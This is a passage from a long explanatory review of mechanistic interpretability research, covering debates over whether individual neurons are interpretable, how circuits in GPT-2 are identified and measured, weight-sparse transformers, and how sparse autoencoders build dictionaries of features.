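By then Anthropic had given up on the neuron as the unit of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) reported that the neuron had turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and cited the cat-and-car neuron as an example. Much of the field turned to learned dictionaries of features instead.

### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, who had helped write *Zoom In* and now worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons because it misread its own evidence. He calls the essay informal, and his working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks that researchers can study directly, without first training a second model to untangle them.

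The argument starts with unit 4e:55, which Cammarata now describes as a detector of V shapes, according to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spreading jets of fireboats also excite it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The older feature visualisations misled people because InceptionV1's training pictures contain so many cats and dogs that the algorithm, when searching for the strongest response, added whiskers and fur to the V.

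This explanation is better than an after-the-fact story about what cats and cars have in common, because it covers pictures unrelated to the original puzzle and also predicts what should switch the unit off. It also suggests that the trouble in 2020 came partly from expecting a unit to stand for an object with a name. Researchers looked for one such object, found two, and concluded that the unit was a mixture. If Cammarata is right, the neuron comparison led researchers to overclaim in both directions, by giving some units names that only partly fit and by calling others tangled because nobody had found the right description.

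Cammarata reinterprets the car circuit in a similar way. He reports that the supposed dog units turned out to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which would include many cars. He adds that no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination of units, as the original account of superposition required. It was the only such circuit that he and Olah published, and he knows of no others.

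Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to an old architecture and weak tools. In a model with later design improvements but the same training data and size, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single unit covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. In a harsher test he describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things into the same neuron, it should have done so there. But the 10 neurons were readable, only broader, and one unit for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors.

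For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14. Some of the difference must come from the definition of a job. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, and says he kept a rough number partly because early readers felt lost without it.

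Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones, and further uses from those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but whether the neuron still has a single job is debatable. A long enough chain of associations can link almost any two things, so the explanation is informative only when the researcher can watch the new uses develop during training. Cammarata says he has done this and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

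### Tests and replies

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one computational role or one that far outweighed the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model using that description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire.

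That is a fairly easy test, since a vague description such as "text about sport" would pass it for many neurons. The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working outside Goodfire, found something similar with a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the Gospels (John the evangelist). Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts.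 In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The "John" neuron suggests that researchers probably paid too little attention to how neurons affect a model's output. Hubel and Wiesel studied sensory cells, where the obvious question is what stimulus makes a cell fire. Much of the work on language-model neurons addressed only that question, although a language model's task is to produce the next word. Cammarata gives an example of the same mistake, a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. The curve-detector work did cover output, as one of its seven arguments was about what later units do with it.

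Neurons also have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

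The most detailed criticism concerns scale. Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but because the largest has far more neurons, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18% once inneratom-ai counted an always-active block that Goodfire had left untouched. These results mean that a person who can read every neuron may still be far from understanding how the model chose one word, though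 they don't show that individual neurons are unreadable.

Several established researchers made a related complaint. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that he thought it used the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

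Others think the essay is right about neurons but that its conclusion has narrower implications than it seems to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons. If so, legible neurons would be little evidence about the rest of the network. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring the company or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

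*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), returns to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a description that fits a neuron on one collection of text may fail on another. This matters because people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models would do in unfamiliar situations. The 90% figure has not yet had an outside test, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check it.

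## What does the word "circuit" assume about how a network computes?

Researchers look for circuits to explain how neurons work together, which even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would leave out. The word comes from three other fields, which make different assumptions about how a circuit's parts relate.

In electronics, a circuit is made of parts with fixed functions. A resistor does the same thing in a radio as in a toaster, and parts affect one another only through wires that an engineer can draw in a diagram. In neuroscience, a circuit is a group of connected nerve cells that together produce some behaviour, such as a reflex. Neuroscientists often start from the behaviour and look for the cells behind it, which assumes that the behaviour has its own cells and that it makes sense to draw a boundary around them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say in *Everything, Everywhere,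 All at Once* that this search inspired the search for circuits in artificial networks.

Interpretability researchers borrowed the idea of a motif, a recurring pattern of connections, from systems biology, where it describes, for example, networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Researchers can identify a motif without deciding where a function begins and ends, because the same pattern can occur in many places and serve a different function in each. Olah and colleagues found one in how InceptionV1 detects dogs. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. They thought that studying such patterns might matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits. They also mentioned in a note that features such as ears and snouts influence the later units by more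 direct routes, so the diagram of two pathways leaves out some of the connections.

Most later work on language models took the neuroscientists' approach of choosing a behaviour and looking for the parts responsible. But instead of wires, a transformer has a residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, so any component can affect any later one. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. If each head's three kinds of input count separately, there are 32,491 possible connections between components, so a researcher who draws a circuit in this model is mostly deciding which connections to leave out.

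### A program that never had source code

Elhage and colleagues also likened their work to recovering source code from a compiled program. Compiling turns the code programmers write into a binary, a long string of instructions for the processor. Someone who has only the binary can sometimes work out what the program does. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah called this "quite a deep analogy" and matched the network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

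Olah concluded from this that finding understandable variables is arguably "the central task" of mechanistic interpretability, and that dividing the network into modules is helpful but less essential. Nobody can test a network on every possible input, because there are too many. Programmers have the same problem and get around it by reading the code, which is short compared with a list of all the program's possible inputs. But a reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for.

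Researchers rarely write down so plainly how a comparison led to a priority. But Olah had been studying individual neurons for years before he wrote the note, so the comparison may have justified a choice he had already made. Personal background probably mattered too. On his blog, Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage connects his habit of thinking about transformers in software terms to his career as a software engineer, and calls it one lens among others.

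In a recorded talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah himself points out an obvious gap in the comparison, which is that networks never had source code. A binary contains variables because a programmer put them there, so by Hesse's rule about causes, the readable variables in programs give little reason to expect them in networks. Olah's note gives a better reason, drawn from networks themselves. The cut-off at zero applies to each neuron separately, so features tend to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programs to store things in whole bytes.

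The wish to recover a procedure from a network is older than the comparison with software. Barez and colleagues trace it to the early 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that step between a fixed number of states) from recurrent networks. The software comparison seems to have added the expectation that the procedure would be an algorithm with named steps.

Elhage and colleagues looked for such algorithms in transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and found induction heads. They called the omission of MLP blocks "a major weakness" and explained that they had had much less success understanding them.

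### Finding a circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the answer to trace how GPT-2 small finds it.

1. They chose a score. A model gives every token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Their score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.
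2. They wrote matching sentences with three unrelated names, so that the grammar stayed the same but no name was the right answer.
3. They looked for heads that affect the output directly, by a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent straight to the output with what it would have sent for the three-name sentence. If the score fell sharply, the head had been supplying something the answer needed. Three heads near the end of the network stood out.
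4. They tested what those heads do. The heads attended mainly to "Mary". When the researchers fed a name through them, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads.
5. They repeated the patching one stage further back, to see which heads influenced where the Name Movers attend. Four heads turned their attention away from "John". A further round found the heads that tell those four that "John" has occurred twice.

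The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, a method called mean ablation. The score fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

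This explained behavior that nobody had programmed, and did so more specifically than a list of important parts would. But several of the findings don't fit the comparison to an electrical circuit well. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had found completing repeated sequences, here mainly signal the position of the repeated name, so their function is not fixed. Two other heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident, but an engineer would be unlikely to include such parts in a circuit.

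The circuit also leaves out all the MLP blocks, which the researchers kept running throughout. Removing any one block except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit also doesn't explain how the model predicts that a name should come next, because the three-name sentences require a name there too, and averaging over them preserves that information.

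### When removing a part changes nothing

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over their function. The researchers added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit.

A toy case shows why backups are a problem for the method. Suppose two components, A and B, each send the signal 3, and the output is the larger of the two signals. Removing either component leaves the output at 3, so someone who removes parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Deleting everything except A also leaves the output at 3, so A alone passes as "the circuit" with a perfect score and no unnecessary parts. B alone passes too. Only removing both, which reduces the output to 0, shows that the output depends on the pair.

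Wang and colleagues discussed a similar case, with two identical circuits joined by an OR, and designed a test for it. They called an explanation complete if the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. In the toy case, removing A leaves the circuit "A" with 0 and the full device with 3, so the circuit fails. They could not try every combination of the 26 heads. Random combinations gave small gaps, but a deliberate search for large gaps found some of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. They reported that the circuit was incomplete by their own standard. They had considered the possibility of a second mechanism even though they used the word "circuit".

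They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. But dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation, which they called the hydra effect, in models trained without dropout.

Neuroscientists have faced this problem in animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region immediately impaired the birds' singing, while permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. The immediate effect arose partly because silencing the region disturbed other regions. In mice, Li and colleagues separated the possibilities by doing what the toy case calls for. When they silenced one side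 of an area that prepares movements, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. This suggested that each side could restore the other.

In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik made fun of studying a system one part at a time. His imaginary biologists buy identical radios and remove parts, as they would knock out genes, to see which removals stop the music. One laboratory finds that a metal aerial is essential and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that the radio plays without the aerial but needs a graphite rod, which it names the Really Important Component. The two sides argue until somebody discovers the switch that determines which of the two the radio uses. Lazebnik had no objection to the idea of a circuit. He wanted biologists to draw diagrams as exact as an engineer's, because knowing which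 parts are essential is not enough to understand how a radio works or to tune one.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn. About 1,560 removals stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Some transistors were essential to only one game, even though they carry out simple operations, such as adding, that have nothing to do with any particular game. A neuroscientist might have mistaken one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves of transistors against the brightness of the screen, and some looked convincing but were just as uninformative.

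The chip is literally a circuit, so the failure counts against the belief that removing parts will reveal what they do, not against the metaphor. Better access to the device would not have helped much, since Jonas and Kording could already record every transistor at every moment. The experiments lacked a hypothesis about the intermediate operations, such as adding and storing, that connect transistors to games. Wang and colleagues were better placed because they had a hypothesis for each class of heads and tested several of them separately. Many circuit papers show only what Hu and colleagues call causal relevance, meaning that a component matters, without showing what it does.

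### How the score depends on the method of removal

The 87% also depends on how the experiment is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again with different methods. They removed connections instead of whole heads, removed heads at every word position instead of only at the positions outside the circuit, or replaced activations with those from a single other sentence (resampling) instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit put the wrong name ahead. The version that best matched the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues had a median score well over 100%.

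Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Averaging the scores before taking a percentage gave a lower figure than taking a percentage for each sentence and averaging those. The percentages for individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands, so a good average could hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

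Part of the trouble is that different kinds of removal test different things. Suppose that A and B in the toy case send 3 on every input. Setting both to zero reduces the output to 0, but replacing both with their averages changes nothing, because the averages are also 3. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer that outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. That connection counts as part of the circuit if the researcher sets it to zero, but not if the researcher resamples it.

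This affected a benchmark on which three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on that transformer. All three were using resampling, or an approximation to it, while the official answer assumed zeros. They scored perfectly when each was adjusted to test individual connections and compared with the answer for resampling. Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zeros suit a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, while averages suit one who takes that for granted.

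Later work has run into the same difficulty. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences that are briefly ambiguous to a reader, and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.07 and another with 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and resampling them, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. We would not expect whether a part belongs to an electrical circuit to depend on how it was removed.

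### Do the published circuits pass as circuits?

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the assumptions into three statistical tests. A perfect circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random input (equivalence). Once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model (independence). Each connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random (minimality).

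| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year in a date range ("greater than") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that passed every test come from transformers that researchers built by compiling a hand-written program into the weights, so these networks had source code. The other four circuits come from trained models, and the two that failed every test are both in GPT-2 small, the largest model of the group.

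These are strict tests, and failing them doesn't make a circuit worthless. The indirect-object circuit was still significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

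A radio is supposed to have one correct circuit diagram. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual standards in interpretability also pick out a single explanation of a neural network. They used networks small enough to check every candidate, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned XOR (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on). Many different subgraphs reproduced the network's behaviour without error. A single subgraph also allowed several consistent accounts of which logical steps its neurons performed. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a single explanation either, since incompatible algorithms fitted perfectly and one algorithm fitted in several places.

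*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in GPT-2, on the task that Wang and colleagues had made famous. The researchers searched for a subgraph that could do the task by itself, with every other connection set to zero, and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The first search kept 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Both subgraphs chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections in either.

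Chen and colleagues argue that earlier researchers assumed, mostly without saying so, that each ability has one mechanism. Wang and colleagues' completeness test shows that they had considered the possibility of several in 2022, but later benchmarks largely left it out. Some score a method by how closely it recovers one official circuit, and others reward the smallest circuit that works. In the toy case, the first kind would penalise finding B when the official circuit was A, and the second would penalise reporting both. The assumption of a single circuit did more harm in the benchmarks than in the original research, because it became part of how people judged methods.

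GPT-2 may not use both of these subgraphs, because choosing which of 32,491 connections to keep is itself a kind of training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2020 that selecting which connections to keep in a network with random weights can produce a good image classifier, even though the network had not been classifying images before the selection. Chen and colleagues also found a subgraph with only three connections that did the task. Three connections could hardly carry out the procedure that Wang and colleagues described, which suggests that preferring one of two names to the other is an easy test. The search may have created some of the alternative mechanisms instead of finding ones that GPT-2 already used.

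Chen and colleagues think their results invalidate the habit of calling a discovered circuit *the* mechanism, but not the search for circuits. Other evidence suggests that some of the variety comes from the choice of inputs and methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes work in which different templates for the indirect-object sentence led to systematically different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices, such as the kind of ablation and the wording of the prompt. The resulting circuits resembled one another more than random subgraphs of the same size, but they scored 0.01 on a measure of functional agreement, where 0 is chance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

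An algorithm may be more stable than the components that run it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the heads involved changed. If that holds generally, the comparison with software fits better than the comparison with wiring, because a program remains the same when it runs on different hardware. Méloux and colleagues also raise the option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the model, instead of seeking a unique one.

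### Predictions, and networks trained to have circuits

The best defence of circuits is that they can yield correct predictions. If the model finds "Mary" by discarding the name that occurs twice, then mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, which should do no harm, the share was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. Still, the circuit let them predict correctly which of two very similar sentences would cause errors, whereas no such prediction follows from the Donkey Kong transistor.

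In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to fit the description. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they forced nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then wrote simple tasks in Python and, for each task, removed the parts of the network that it did not need.

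In one task, the sparse model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. It does this with two neurons and an attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, the other registers which kind, and the head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to the end of the text. A person can follow every step from the weights. In another task, the model had to tell how deeply a list was nested, and the circuit did this by averaging a signal over the whole context. The researchers correctly predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake.

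These sparse networks come much closer to what an engineer means by a circuit, with few wires and parts whose jobs people can state. They show that a transformer can learn to compute this way from ordinary training text, which was not obvious beforehand. One result suggests that ordinary transformers do not compute this way, since their circuits were about 16 times as large as those in sparse models with similar skill at predicting text. Some of that difference may come from looking at individual neurons when ordinary models store features across many of them, so ordinary models may still have compact circuits, though not in the form that the sparse models have.

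Sparse models also need far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Nobody is likely to build a leading chatbot this way soon. They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the activations of the two, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model would produce a matching change in the ordinary one. The early results were encouraging but covered only simple behaviours. This is the most direct way to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, because the connection can be tested. If an edit that should alter one behaviour in the ordinary model alters several, or none, then the readable circuit describes only the sparse model.

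## Why did researchers expect a dictionary of features, and did they find one?

Gao and colleagues got readable circuits by changing how they trained the network. Researchers who want to understand an existing network can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations, without changing the network itself. They call the list of features the autoencoder learns a "dictionary", a word with two meanings that lead people to expect different things.

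### Dictionaries of signals and dictionaries of words

In signal processing, a dictionary is a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that engineers add together to describe signals. Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave a famous example in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996). Their algorithm learned a set of small patterns from photographs of natural scenes, so that adding a few together would roughly reproduce any small piece of a photograph. Most of the patterns were bars and edges at particular angles, much like the slits of light that excited Hubel and Wiesel's cells. But the patterns in a dictionary don't have to mean anything, and there can be many good sets. Engineers get a different set if they allow more patterns or demand a closer match, and they judge it by how well it works.

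People commonly think of a dictionary as a settled list of words and their meanings. Someone who thinks of a network's features this way will probably expect one correct list, with one meaning per entry and nothing missing once the list is long enough. Real dictionaries don't meet any of these expectations, since lexicographers disagree about where one sense of a word ends and the next begins. But as with Black's wolves, the metaphor's effect depends more on what people commonly believe about dictionaries than on the facts.

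Mathematics gives these expectations some support under strict conditions. If every signal is a sum of a few vectors from a hidden list, and those vectors are different enough from one another, an algorithm can recover them, apart from their order and scale. This guarantee assumes that such a list exists, and Barez and colleagues think the features of large language models are probably too similar to one another for the guarantee to apply.

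The hope for a complete list of features probably did not come from the word "dictionary". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) already wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" a year before the word became prominent, and they mostly called the list an "overcomplete basis". They wanted it for safety, because with a complete list researchers could start to show that a model contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. The everyday sense of "dictionary" was already in use too. The same paper refers to an earlier "semantic dictionary", an interface that matched a vision network's neurons with pictures of what they detect.

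### Why a network might hold more features than neurons

The argument for superposition starts from the premise that most features are rare. Language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers who wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, and such names presumably make up less than one token in a million. A neuron reserved for one of these people would be inactive nearly all the time. Since overlapping features interfere only when they occur together, training should push a network to let many rare features share neurons.

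Elhage and colleagues tested this on a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without overlap, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons.

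This shows that superposition can happen and explains when it is useful. But the researchers chose the five features themselves, so a correct list existed before training, much as source code exists for a compiled program. Nobody wrote such a list for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Their working definition of a feature was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. The definition also assumes that large networks would all dedicate neurons to the same properties, which is close to assuming that there is one correct list.

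*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* next proposed that if few features are active at a time, researchers might recover them by looking for directions that give every activation a short description. This is reasonable, but it may not find the true features, because even if they are sparse and give short descriptions, other sets of directions might do so too.

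### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

An SAE works in two stages. Given a layer's activations x, it first computes a strength for each of its m entries:

f(x) = max(0, Wx + c)

W is a table of learned weights and c a list of learned constants. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one entry, with length 1, and b is another learned constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of text:

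‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries, and a larger λ pushes more of those strengths to zero. The directions must have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could double the directions and halve the strengths, which would halve the penalty without making the description sparser.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a single feature is present at strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which gives a strength f of 0.9. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. A top-k SAE, for example, keeps the k strongest entries for each input and sets the others to zero.

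The formula rewards accuracy and brevity. It doesn't account for meaning or for what the network later does with the activations, so researchers have to hope that brief descriptions will also be meaningful. *Sparsify*, a research agenda that relied heavily on the method, conceded that the justification was "simply that it appears to work", together with a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features.

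A small example shows how brevity can produce the wrong list. Take again three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and call them a, b and c:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a and b are both present at strength 1, the activations are their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An SAE with only the entries a, b and c must use two of them to describe this sum, at a penalty of 2λ. If there is room for a fourth entry pointing along the sum, that entry alone describes it at a penalty of λ. Both descriptions are exact, so training favours the fourth entry, meaning "a and b together", even though the network has only three features. With room for six entries, the other two pairs get entries as well. If the features always came in pairs, the best list of three entries would be the three pairs, with none of the actual features.

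A combined entry also reduces the penalty at angles other than 120 degrees. The sum of two features at right angles has length 1.41, so a combined entry incurs a penalty of 1.41λ instead of 2λ. The list that training produces therefore depends on how many entries the researcher allows and which features tend to occur together.

### What Anthropic found

Bricken and colleagues analysed 512 neurons from a one-layer transformer. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One entry in that SAE responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate this entry, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron behaves like this, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

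The downstream effects are the most persuasive evidence, because they play no part in training the SAE. When the researchers removed the entry's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced an entry to a high value, the model wrote text that matched the entry's description.

To check that these entries were not exceptional, one of the researchers scored a sample of entries and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest SAE kept 94.5%. In the general announcement, Bricken and colleagues made the modest claim that there are "better units of analysis than individual neurons", which could be true even if many lists of units were equally good.

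In one passage of the full paper, the researchers went further and conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size. Shorter dictionaries would summarize the ideal one. The conjecture explained two oddities. Some entries responded to a single token wherever it appeared, which looked pointless, and the researchers suggested that each of these merged several true features because the dictionary was too small to separate them. One of the longer dictionaries had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts, and the researchers thought many such entries were probably real, since different words follow "the" in physics and in mathematics. Because the conjecture can explain both entries that seem too broad and entries that seem too narrow, it is hard to see what it rules out.

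But Bricken and colleagues took an "agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features, and they noted that asking for the correct number of features might not make sense. They were much more careful than McDermott's programmers, and they presented the stronger claim as a conjecture that other researchers could test.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Willison reported in a blog post of the same name that they had extracted millions of understandable features, including one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise. This answered the worry that the method would work only on toy models, but it didn't show that the list of features was complete.

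*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses how much the largest dictionaries leave out. OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

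### Longer lists are different lists

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that entries divide as the dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. Their example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 entries had one entry for base64, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. At first the researchers could explain only two of the three, one for letters and one for digits. They later found that the third responds to base64 that decodes into ordinary text.

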